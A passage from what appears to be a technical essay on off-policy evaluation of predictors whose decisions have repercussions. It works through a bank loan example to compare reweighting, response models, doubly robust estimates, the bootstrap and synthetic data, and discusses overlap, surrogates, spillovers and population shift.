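| Low savings | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| High savings | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 50% |

Under the logged predictor, 20% of all applicants end up in distress, and the bank sets this as its limit. Candidate A shifts loans from low savers to high savers, which lowers the distress rate to 17.5%. Candidate B ignores savings and raises the rate to 27.5%.

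### Reweighting the records

If 1,000 records match these percentages exactly, the calculation looks like this:

| Savings and decision | Records | In distress | Weight for A | Weighted distress for A | Weight for B | Weighted distress for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, approved | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 2.5 | 150 |
| Low, refused | 400 | 80 | 1.125 | 90 | 0.625 | 50 |
| High, approved | 400 | 40 | 1.125 | 45 | 0.625 | 25 |
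| High, refused | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | | 175 | | 275 |

Reweighting gives the right answer for both candidates. A real sample would differ from these counts, so the bank also needs an upper bound. If the estimate for A is exactly 17.5% and δ is 10%, the bank needs about 2,330 held-out records to certify A with the Hoeffding bound and about 370 with the t bound.

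Even with 370 records, A would fail the t test about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be above 17.5% as below it. For A to pass nine times out of ten, the bank would need about 1,480 held-out records. With 370 records, B would pass less than once in 1,000 tries.

### Fitting a response model

Suppose an analyst fits a response model by least squares, with one effect for savings and one for the loan. This assumes that a loan changes everyone's risk by the same amount. As the records accumulate, the estimated effect of a loan settles at +15 percentage points, the average of the true effects of +40 for low savers and −10 for high savers.

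| Savings and decision | True distress | Distress according to the response model |
|---|---|---|
| Low, approved | 60% | 40% |
| Low, refused | 20% | 25% |
| High, approved | 10% | 15% |
| High, refused | 20% | 0% |

The response model adds 15 points for each loan, no matter who gets it. It therefore predicts 20% distress for A, B and any other candidate that approves half of all applicants, however many records it has.

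The analyst could easily miss the error, because the response model's average prediction is exactly right for low savers, high savers, approved applicants and refused applicants. The error appears only when the analyst checks each of the four combinations of savings and decision.

It could also lead the bank to deploy a harmful candidate. For a candidate that approves 40% of each group, the response model predicts 18.5% distress, which is within the limit, but the true rate is 26%.

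An interaction term fixes the problem by letting the effect of a loan depend on savings. The response model then approaches the correct 17.5% for A and 27.5% for B. This is easy with one yes-or-no feature, but 20 such features have more than a million combinations, too many to estimate separately. The analyst then has to guess which interactions matter, which reweighting does not require.

### Decisions that never appear in the records

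Reweighting fails in a different way when the records lack overlap. Suppose the logged predictor had approved every high saver and no low savers. The records then contain only approvals of high savers and refusals of low savers. Both have a weight of 0.9 for A, which gives an estimate of 13.5%. This is too low because it leaves out the low savers A would approve and the high savers it would refuse. The estimate for B is 7.5%, so B looks safer than A even though it is more harmful.

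The average weight is a sign of the problem, because it should be close to 1 but is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Some analysts self-normalise, meaning they divide by the total weight instead of the number of records. This hides the warning sign and gives 15% for both candidates, which is just the distress rate in the records.

We can't estimate a response model from these records either. Everyone with high savings got a loan and nobody with low savings did, so a regression can't separate the effect of the loan from the effect of savings.

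The bank can still work out a range for the overall distress rate under A. A would make one of the unrecorded decisions for 10% of applicants. The overall rate would be 13.5% if none of them ended up in distress and 23.5% if all of them did. The 20% limit lies inside this range, so the bank cannot certify A however many records it has.

A further assumption can narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that average outcomes change only gradually as people's features change, and uses this to bound the part that the records leave out. Suppose the bank assumes that, after the same decision, low and high savers differ in distress by at most 30 points. The upper end for A then falls to 18%, and A passes, ignoring sampling error. But the bank cannot tell from its records which cap is right, and in this example 30 points is too low, because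 the two groups differ by 50 points after a loan. With a cap of 50 points, the upper end is exactly 20%, which leaves no room for sampling error.

Another common remedy is to drop people for whom there is no overlap. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population the estimate describes. Here, dropping them would leave nobody, because each group lacks records of one of the decisions A might make.

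### Decisions that appear only rarely

Overlap can hold and still give little protection. Suppose the logged predictor approved 0.1% of low savers and 99.9% of high savers. For A, each record of an approved low saver or a refused high saver then has a weight of 100. About 82% of samples of 500 records contain no such record of a person in distress.

In those samples, the estimate for A is usually close to 13.5%, and the t bound adds less than 2 points because the sample standard deviation of the weighted outcomes is about 0.3, while the true value is about 2. The t bound falls below the true 17.5% in about three quarters of all samples, although δ is 10%. The Hoeffding bound allows for weights of 100 and adds about 480 percentage points, so it is safe but too loose to be useful.

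Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the same failure in simulations of rare events. A simulation can produce many relevant cases with moderate weights, and a reassuringly low sample variance, before it produces any with huge weights. Until then, the estimate can be far too low.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also warn against judging accuracy by the sample variance. They prove that the number of records needed typically grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the candidate's distribution is from the logged one. This rule is unreliable when a few weights are extreme. In the loan example, it would put the number needed at one or two. Their full theorem includes a separate term for extreme weights, which in this example disappears only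 at about 6,900 records.

Reweighting the absence of distress instead would make the error less dangerous here too. In a typical sample with no large weights, about 77% of applicants would appear to avoid distress under A. This implies a distress rate of 23%, so A would fail a test it should pass.

### Using weighted records to correct a response model

A doubly robust estimate starts with a response model's prediction and corrects it with reweighted records. For each record, the analyst computes

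V̂(x) + w × (R − R̂(x, a))

V̂(x) is the predicted repercussion for a person with features x under the candidate, and R̂(x, a) is the predicted repercussion for that person after the recorded decision a. R is the actual repercussion, and w is the importance weight.

On the original records, which have overlap, the response model without the interaction predicts 20% for A. Approved low savers and refused high savers were in distress 20 points more often than the model predicted, and the other two combinations 5 points less often. Multiplying these errors by A's weights and averaging over all records gives a correction of −2.5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 17.5%. For B, the correction is +7.5 points, which gives the correct 27.5%.

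The correction removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate for A more precise. The variance per record is about 0.145, compared with 0.141 for plain reweighting. Jiang and Li (2016) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance for a single decision has three sources: differences between applicants, chance in the logged decisions, and chance in the outcomes. A response model can reduce only the part due to chance in the decisions.

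For A, that part is less than 0.001 under plain reweighting, so a response model can remove almost nothing, and its errors add about 0.004. For B, that part is 0.167 of a total of 0.471. The same faulty response model reduces the total to 0.35, so the bank would need about a quarter fewer records for the same precision. A perfect response model would reduce the total to 0.30.

Jiang and Li also prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate that makes no assumptions about how people respond. For A, the limit is about 0.1408, and plain reweighting already has a variance of 0.1413. An analyst who wants much more precision has to assume something about the response, and Jiang and Li warn that each such assumption makes the estimate less credible.

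The method is called doubly robust because it can tolerate an error in either the response model or the logged probabilities. Suppose the bank wrongly believed that the logged predictor had approved half of each group. Plain reweighting would then estimate 23.2% distress for A. A doubly robust estimate that used the response model with the interaction would still be correct, at 17.5%. But with the simpler response model, both parts would be wrong and the estimate would be 13.6%, further from the correct value than the 20% that model alone predicts.

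A doubly robust estimate may be biased if the analyst fits the response model on the same records used for the correction. It also does not solve the overlap problem, because there are no records to correct the predictions for decisions that were never made.

### How much doubly robust estimates helped in experiments

Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences of decisions by applying the correction at every step. They first tested it on the mountain car problem that Thomas and colleagues also used. The logged policy acted at random for up to 100 steps. Jiang and Li divided 5,000 histories between fitting a model and computing the correction.

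With a suitable division of the histories between fitting the model and correcting it, the doubly robust estimate had smaller errors than plain or self-normalised reweighting of all 5,000 histories, for all four candidate policies. Even with a constant guess in place of the fitted model, it was more accurate than reweighting most of the time. To use all the histories, Jiang and Li also suggest fitting a model on each half, correcting it with the other half, and averaging the two estimates.

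The doubly robust method's advantage was less consistent in a sailing problem with 2,500 histories. Self-normalised reweighting did as well for two of the four candidates. For another, the doubly robust method clearly beat both reweighting and the fitted model.

A third test used records of a charity's contacts with potential donors. Because nobody knew the true value of an untried policy, Jiang and Li built a simulator from the records and treated its results as the truth. A variant of their estimator, which assumes that the fitted transition probabilities are correct, was the most accurate in every case. But they fitted those probabilities in the same way as the simulator's, so the assumption was bound to be nearly true. The test is therefore weak evidence of the variant's accuracy for donors whose behaviour the model describes badly.

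Jiang and Li also used the estimates to decide whether to replace a policy. In mountain car, the algorithm switched to the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound if that bound was above the old policy's value. The doubly robust version gained much more than the reweighting version, which could not accept policies very different from the old one.

However, most of the candidates in that test were good, so a reckless algorithm would also have done well. Jiang and Li therefore ran a second test with candidates designed to be worse than the old policy. At the same level of caution, the doubly robust version was about as safe as reweighting, and both became less safe as that level fell.

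### Confidence intervals from repeated model fitting

A response model's prediction also needs a margin for sampling error. An analyst can estimate this margin with the bootstrap, drawing new samples from the records at random, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) draw 2,000 such samples, fit a transition model to each, and use each model to simulate the candidate. They use the lowest 5% of the results to set a 95% lower bound on the candidate's return.

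The spread of the bootstrap results shows how much the fitted model depends on which records are in the file, but it doesn't show whether the model has the right form. In the loan example, a bank could bootstrap the response model that omits the interaction to test the candidate that approves 40% of each group. With 10,000 records, the 90% upper bound on the distress rate would be about 19%, so the candidate would pass, although its true rate is 26%.

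Hanna and colleagues call their bounds "semi-safe" because the bootstrap offers no guarantee with a limited number of records. They tested two versions, one that relied on the model alone and one that used a self-normalised doubly robust estimate. In the mountain car task, both gave tighter bounds than reweighting, and their bounds were wrong much less often than the permitted 5%, except with extremely little data.

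In the second problem, an agent had to steer around cliffs, and Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted a model of the wrong form. The version that relied on the model alone gave a bound that stayed too cautious even with plenty of data. It was partly luck that the bound was too cautious, since a different model error could have made it too optimistic, as in the loan example. The doubly robust version recovered from the model's error with enough data, but with little data it did worse than reweighting without a model.

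Self-normalised weights can also bias the estimate when there are few records. With a single record, the weights cancel and the estimate is that record's outcome. In the loan example, the estimate for both A and B would then average 20%, the rate under the logged predictor. As records accumulate, the estimate moves towards the candidate's true rate. With few records, a harmful candidate can therefore look safer than it is when compared with a fixed limit. Hanna and colleagues consider this bias harmless when testing only whether the candidate beats the current policy, since it pulls the estimate towards the current policy's result but not past it.

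They recommend the doubly robust version when nobody knows how good the model is, and reweighting with a strict bound when safety must be guaranteed and there is enough data. If the logged probabilities are unknown, the model-based version may be the only option.

In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit one transition model, use it to generate complete artificial datasets, and analyse these like the original. They prove that their intervals reach the stated coverage as the data grow, a proof the earlier method lacked. The proof assumes that the candidate's decisions all appear in the records and that the model estimates every combination of state and action separately, which is equivalent to including the interaction in the loan example.

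The proof does not cover small samples. In one simulation with 100 histories, 93% of the method's 95% intervals contained the true value, and they were about 11% narrower than intervals from resampling whole histories. In a harder problem, only 72% of the method's intervals contained the true value with 50 histories, rising to 86% with 100 and 95% with 500.

### Adding synthetic records

A bank with few records could simulate more applicants and add them to its file. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can go wrong and proposes two ways to use simulated data while correcting for its errors.

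The first method, DR-PPI, estimates a candidate's average result. In the loan example, the bank would fit the response model to half of the records and simulate many applicants under A, which gives 20% distress. For each record in the other half, it would take the weighted outcome and subtract the simulated distress of applicants with the same savings. The differences average −2.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 17.5%. The bank would then swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, if there is overlap, the method's intervals reach the stated coverage as the real and synthetic data grow, even if the simulator is wrong.

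They tested 95% intervals in simulations of stock control, sepsis treatment and a running robot, and on hospital records of patients who received potassium. The table shows the width of the intervals for the average result.

| Test | Reweighting, normal approximation | Reweighting, bootstrap | DR-PPI | Synthetic records simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 | 55 (missed the true value) |
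| Sepsis | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) |
| Robot | 281.9 | 271.7 | 281.8 | 151.9 (missed) |
| Potassium | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) |

Simply adding synthetic records to the real ones produced very narrow intervals around the wrong value, because the synthetic records outnumbered the real ones and nothing corrected the errors in the synthetic data. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated runs, but sepsis was the only case where they were clearly narrower than the intervals from reweighting.

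The small gains may be partly due to the form of the correction. DR-PPI compares each weighted outcome with the outcomes of simulated people who had the same starting point, regardless of the recorded decision. It therefore doesn't reduce the noise from the logged decisions, as Jiang and Li's version does. For candidate B, even with unlimited simulated applicants, DR-PPI would lower the variance per record only from 0.47 to 0.46, compared with 0.35 for Jiang and Li's estimate.

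The second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for people who share a starting point, such as patients at the same stage of a disease. It measures how far real results differ from simulated ones for similar people and reweights these differences to fit the candidate. It then takes the range containing the middle 95% of the reweighted differences and adds it to the simulated average. In repeated runs, between 92% and 98% of the intervals contained the true value. However, the theorem covers the difference for a new pair of real and simulated histories, not the average difference. A severe harm that affects 1% of people can fall outside the middle 95% and still shift the average.

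Both methods also depend on accurate logged probabilities. In the stock-control problem, the logged policy chose each of 11 order sizes about 9.1% of the time. Mandyam and colleagues gave the methods probabilities that were one percentage point too high for five of the sizes and one point too low for five others. These small errors multiplied over 20 decisions, and coverage fell from 96% to 90% for DR-PPI and from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen.

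The potassium test used real patients, but its design makes overlap doubtful. The logged group received lower doses, and the candidate policy represented the treatment of patients who received higher doses. If nobody in the logged group ever received a high dose, their records contain no evidence about its effects. Mandyam and colleagues estimated both policies from the data, and a fitted policy can assign a small probability to a dose that no patient in the group received.

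They suggest choosing whichever of DR-PPI and bootstrapped reweighting gives the narrower interval. This is risky for a safety decision. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the narrower one could miss it up to 10% of the time. An interval can also be narrow because the sample happens to contain none of the rare records with large weights, as in the loan example with 500 records.

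## What each approach needs from the data and what it promises

Doubly robust estimates, like all the other methods, depend on what an organisation recorded and on conditions that its records cannot confirm.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption those data cannot confirm | Promise | When data are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEIA | randomised predictions, their probabilities, later repercussions | a prediction has the same effect whichever predictor makes it | average within a limit, with probability at least 1 − δ | returns no predictor |
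| Reweighted histories | whole randomised histories with probabilities | people will respond as they did before | return at least at a required level, with probability at least 1 − δ | keeps the old policy |
| SPIBB | single steps taken under a known policy | the recorded state includes everything relevant | loss no larger than a stated amount, with probability at least 1 − δ | copies the old policy where records are thin |
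| Performative Risk Control | new records at each threshold | the population responds no faster than the user assumes | risk within a limit at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ | stays near the safe starting threshold |
| Outcome curve | scores and repayment rates | how much a loan or refusal changes a score | a forecast for one round | still gives a forecast |
| Simulated recommender users | slates and choices | how preferences lead to choices | none, only a penalty | still gives a forecast |
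| Plug-in optimisation | records from several trial deployments | the form of the population's response | a bound on excess risk that the user cannot compute | still recommends a predictor |

The methods that state a δ all have a fallback when data are scarce, while the others give an answer from any amount of data. This difference does not match the split between model-free and model-based methods, since SPIBB fits a transition model and still falls back on the old policy.

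### Records from a fixed cut-off

Many predictors apply a fixed cut-off, which leaves nothing to reweight. An analyst can still compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. This is called a regression discontinuity design.

Wisconsin's dropout predictor estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, then added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03. It labeled students high-risk if the upper figure was below 0.785, low-risk if the lower figure was above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. The state advised schools to help high-risk students first.

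*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares students whose upper figure was within 0.01 of the cut-off. Students on either side had almost the same predicted risk but different labels. The paper fits a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and takes the gap between the lines at the cut-off as the effect of the label. This assumes that, without the label, graduation rates would change smoothly with the score, which would be false if, for example, another support programme used the same cut-off.

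A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.1). The intervals are wide because few students were close enough to a cut-off. The predictor had scored about 215,000 students with known graduation outcomes, but the two comparisons used only 1,888 and 2,746 of them. A wider window would include more students but make the straight lines a worse approximation.

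Perdomo and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out that the labels had no effect. THEIA's standard would be easier to meet. With δ = 10%, the estimate of 4.8 points would just pass a one-sided test that the high-risk label does not lower graduation rates (p ≈ 0.08).

That result would apply only to students at the cut-off, and a new predictor would usually change the labels of others too. For example, if the state lowered the cut-off to 0.70, students with upper figures between 0.70 and 0.785 would lose their high-risk labels, but the comparison covers only those at the top of this range. It also cannot detect any effect of the scores themselves, which the state published with the labels, because they barely differ across the cut-off.

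Perdomo and colleagues also consider a very different candidate, which would select students using only information about their schools and districts. They argue that it would improve graduation rates at least as much as the existing predictor, for any effect of support in the range they estimated. To reach this conclusion, they assume that support works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. They needed this simple response model because the comparison at the cut-off could not evaluate a candidate that selects different students.

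### Designing the randomness in advance

An organisation that plans ahead can randomise some of its decisions and record the probabilities, as First Macro Bank could with its lottery. It then has to decide which probabilities to use. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which ones make a reweighted estimate most accurate. If the designer knows nothing about the candidate or the outcomes, giving every action the same probability minimises the worst-case error. If the designer knows both, the best probability for each action is proportional to

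π × √μ

where π is the candidate's probability of taking the action and μ is the probability of the outcome after it. More of the records then come from actions that the candidate would take and that often lead to the outcome.

In one simulation by Douglas and colleagues, a recommender could show any of 10,000 items, and the candidate policy chose among the 10 best. They collected 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the 10 items with the highest estimated success rates. These records gave as accurate an estimate of the candidate's performance as 100,000 records of uniformly random recommendations, but they would be useless for evaluating a candidate that recommended other items. For a site that plans to evaluate several candidates, Douglas and colleagues derive probabilities of showing each item that make the records usable for all of them. They also suggest simpler policies that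 favour promising items while giving others some chance of being shown.

They measure a benefit, such as whether a user plays a recommended song, so their best logging policy also gives users better results than the candidate would. When the outcome is a harm, the same formula produces a logging policy that gives people worse results than the candidate would. To evaluate candidate B in the loan example, the bank would approve 63% of low savers and 41% of high savers. It would need about 60% fewer records than with its actual logged predictor, but 30.6% of applicants would end up in distress during data collection, compared with 27.5% under B.

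The bank can reduce this harm by estimating the share of applicants who avoid distress. The best approval rates are then 41% for low savers and 51% for high savers, and the estimate is almost as precise. Distress falls to 25.7%, still above the bank's limit of 20%. A bank has to make some of the harmful decisions to get good evidence about a harmful candidate.

Many recommenders and chatbots already choose content partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, describe these choices as "micro experiments" that need only better records. Technology firms do not routinely record the probability of each choice, because calculating it for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation and many algorithms can pick an item without it.

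Athey and colleagues propose recording two other things: an item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one it showed. If the unseen item was a third as likely, the system had a 75% chance of choosing the shown item from the pair. An analyst can use that probability as a weight without knowing why the system considered these two items for this user. For a chatbot, the developer can generate a second reply that the user never sees.

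The method estimates the average effect of a feature, such as a friendly tone, as the current system produces it. This estimate can help a developer decide whether to make replies friendlier, but it does not bound the repercussions of a new system that combines friendliness with different content. The method also cannot help with a fixed cut-off, which has no randomness.

### Outcomes that take years to appear

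A bank can only reweight repercussions that have already happened. If it wants to limit borrowers' debts after five years, it has to wait until 2031 to use the decisions it makes in 2026. Ordinary predictors of distant outcomes have the same problem. The Wisconsin predictor for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the five most recent cohorts with known graduation outcomes.

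One way to avoid the wait is to use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for the later one. A bank might use missed payments in the first three months to predict distress after a year. Suppose that, in older records, 50% of borrowers who missed an early payment were in distress a year later, compared with 10% of the others. If 25% of borrowers miss an early payment, the expected distress rate is 20%. If a candidate would reduce the share who miss an early payment to 20%, the expected distress rate would fall to 18%.

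This calculation assumes that the candidate affects distress only through early missed payments. If the candidate reduced missed payments by giving more people loans with a payment holiday, borrowers might be no better off after a year, and the distress rate could stay at 20%. The calculation also assumes that the link between missed payments and distress is the same as in the older records. A bank that reweights the surrogate can still get a high-confidence guarantee, but only about missed payments. A guarantee about distress also requires a response model that connects the two.

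Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, warn that the assumptions behind surrogates are hard to verify, and use a different approach. They describe Uber's system for estimating how late food deliveries affect customers over the following months. For each order, the method adds up a measure of the customer's value, such as spending, over the next K days. It then weights this sum by the inverse of the probability that the delivery would turn out as it did, late or on time.

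Each sum uses the weight of only one delivery, so the weights do not multiply over the horizon as they do with whole histories. However, the result applies only to small changes in the rate of late deliveries. The method can be used without knowing what customers think of the service, but it requires that lateness is effectively random among orders with the same recorded characteristics and that the effects of lateness fade with time.

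Uber's results are confidential, so Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated customers. A faster way of dispatching couriers reduced late deliveries by about 4 percentage points. In a simulated experiment, this raised customer value by 0.9% in the first week and by about 4% in the fourth, and the effect levelled off after 12 to 14 weeks. The increase averaged 5.8% over the last four weeks. From records collected before the change, the method predicted an increase of 5.3% with K at 56 days and 5.6% with K at 70.

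These results depended on good estimates of the probability of a late delivery. With a neural network trained only to predict lateness, the estimated effect was about three times too large. The more accurate results came from a method that weights orders so that late and punctual ones have the same average characteristics. The simulation also guaranteed that lateness was random given those characteristics, which a real company can't confirm from its records.

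### When one person's loan affects another

Suppose each shopkeeper who applies for a loan has one rival, who also applies. Without any loans, each has a 20% risk of distress. A loan lowers the borrower's risk by 10 percentage points and raises the rival's by 10 points, because the borrower draws customers away from the rival. The logged predictor approves half of all applicants at random.

Half of the rivals have loans, so approved applicants end up in distress 15% of the time and refused applicants 25% of the time. Reweighting therefore estimates a distress rate of 15% for a candidate that approves everyone. But if everyone were approved, every rival would have a loan, and the true rate would be 20%, the same as if the bank lent to nobody. With enough records, the candidate would pass a limit of 18% even though its true rate is above it.

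The bank in this example randomised correctly and recorded the right probabilities. The estimate is wrong because the consequences of an approval depend on how many rivals also get loans, and that number differs between the two predictors. The margin is also slightly too narrow, because the formula treats the records of rivals as independent.

If the bank knows who competes with whom, it can reweight pairs of rivals. Both rivals got loans in a quarter of the pairs, and the distress rate in those pairs is the correct 20%. But the weights double with each shop added to the group. With ten competing shops, only 1 group in 1,024 would have ten approvals. The bank could instead use the candidate in some towns and the old predictor in others, but each town would then count as one observation. A response model of competition needs less data, if it correctly describes how shops take customers from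 one another.

Better service could attract more orders, which would then compete for the same couriers. Qiu and colleagues note that their estimates leave out such spillovers, as does the simulated experiment they used as a benchmark. They therefore simulated a second experiment that switched the whole market every three hours between normal and 25% higher courier supply.

This experiment was too short to measure the long-run effect. Across 200 simulated markets, it estimated an average gain in customer value of 2.4%, while the true long-run gain was 10.9%. But it measured the reduction in late deliveries well, at 8.2 percentage points compared with a true 8.5. Multiplying that reduction by the estimated long-run effect of a late delivery gave a gain of 10.7%. This calculation uses late deliveries as a surrogate, which means it assumes that extra couriers affect customer value only by making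 deliveries more punctual.

### When conditions change

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a type of Seldonian algorithm for populations whose make-up changes after training. The user lists the groups whose shares may change and gives either the new shares or a range for each. Shifty returns a predictor only if its upper bound stays within the limit for every mix in the range. The guarantee holds only if people within each group remain like those in the records.

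Giguere and colleagues designed Shifty for static fairness measures, but the same reasoning applies to repercussions. In the loan example, candidate A leads to distress for 24% of low savers and 11% of high savers. With equal numbers of each, the average is 17.5%. If the bank expects low savers to make up between 40% and 60% of future applicants, the highest possible average is 18.8%, which is within the 20% limit before allowing for sampling error. If the share could reach 70%, the average could be 20.1%, and A would fail.

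A wider range therefore makes Shifty more likely to return no solution, which complicates comparisons with other methods. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) discarded the runs in which Shifty found no solution, up to 5 of the 10 at some settings. The remaining runs may have been the easier ones.

A change in how people respond is harder to deal with than a change in the mix of applicants. Suppose a recession raises the risk of distress for a low saver who is refused a loan from 20% to 30%. A's distress rate then rises to 33% among low savers and to 22% overall, even though the mix of applicants is the same. Shifty can allow for a new mix because the records contain each group's distress rate and only the shares are uncertain, but the old records do not contain the new distress rates.

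The bank could add a safety margin by assuming that neither group's rate will rise by more than 2 percentage points. A would still pass at 19.5%, again before accounting for sampling error. But this is an assumption about how people will respond, like the limit on sensitivity in Performative Risk Control.

The effect of a prediction can also change because an organisation uses it differently. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that Wisconsin schools had no fixed instructions for acting on the risk scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The state also expanded its training for schools, so the same label may have led to different help in later years. THEIA does not need records of the help, but its estimate would be out of date if the help changed. With such records, an analyst could model the link from label to help separately from the link from help to graduation,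 and update only the one that had changed.

### Whether model-free methods assume less

Weber and colleagues write that THEIA works under the "weaker assumption" of having only data on an earlier predictor's repercussions. This suggests that when model-free methods and response models can both answer the designer's question, the designer should prefer model-free methods, because they assume less, so their guarantees are more likely to hold.

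Neither approach assumes less than the other, because neither one's assumption follows from the other's. A bank can know how borrowers respond to loans without having records of their later debts, and it can have those records without knowing how borrowers would respond to decisions it has not tried.

A modeller can also reply that overlap, stable conditions and measured outcomes are assumptions too. In Weber and colleagues' 2022 version, the numbered assumptions of the safety theorem included overlap and the requirement that a prediction has the same effect under either predictor. In the 2025 version, the theorem includes only the condition for the confidence bound. The proof still needs the other conditions, but the appendices present them as standard or as properties of the setting.

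The requirement that outcomes be measured can be hard to meet. Suppose a bank's survey reaches 70% of applicants, as the one in Manila did, and reweighting their records gives a distress rate of 17.5%. If the bank knows nothing about the other 30%, the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%. To narrow this range, the bank has to assume something about the people who did not answer.

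The comparison is fairer when both approaches use the same records. Both then need stable conditions, measured outcomes and no spillovers. Reweighting also needs overlap and the correct logged probabilities, while a response model needs the right functional form. An analyst can avoid assuming a form by estimating the response separately for every combination of features and decision, but then the response model needs overlap too.

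Some methods that researchers call model-free also use fitted models. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) evaluates new ways for tutoring software to choose exercises. It compares "model-free" reweighting with model-based and doubly robust estimates on four datasets, the largest with about 3 million answers from 100,000 students. The reweighting does not model how likely a student is to answer an exercise correctly, but it does use each student's ability and each exercise's difficulty, which the researchers estimated with the Rasch model, a statistical model of test answers.

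Girard and colleagues also had to estimate the logged probabilities, because they did not have the software's decision rule. They acknowledge that students may have chosen some exercises themselves, using knowledge of their own abilities that is not in the records. Each ability estimate also uses the student's complete record, including answers given after the choice under evaluation, which the software could not have used at the time.

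Making fewer assumptions does not necessarily make a method's guarantee more likely to hold. That depends on whether the remaining assumptions are true and how much damage a false one does. In the loan example, a lack of overlap and a missing interaction each made a harmful candidate look safe, while in Lin and Zrnic's lending example, a response model of the wrong form did little damage.

The two kinds of method also do not always address the same question. THEIA applies only to predictions that the records cover, so it needs no assumptions about applicants whom a bank has always refused. This is a good reason to trust its results for those predictions, but it does not help a bank decide whether to start lending to the applicants it has always refused.

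A defender of model-free methods can answer that an organisation can make some of their assumptions true. If it draws its decisions at random and records the probabilities, it ensures overlap and prevents hidden information from influencing the draw. Douglas and colleagues make this point about their own setting, where the designer controls the randomisation. An organisation can also budget for follow-up surveys and randomise whole towns to deal with some spillovers. Model-based methods assume that people respond according to a chosen formula, which an organisation cannot ensure by design.

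This is the best argument for model-free methods, but it applies only to organisations that had already built randomness into their decisions. A lender that has used a fixed cut-off for ten years cannot add randomness to its old records. Modellers can also use randomised records to estimate the effects of decisions without bias from hidden information and to check whether the response model has the right form.

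A designer also cannot control whether conditions stay stable. After the bank switches to a new predictor, it can check for changes by still drawing a small share of its decisions from the old one and comparing their repercussions with those in the old records. But if the repercussion is distress after a year, the bank will not find out that the response has changed until at least a year after the first affected decisions.
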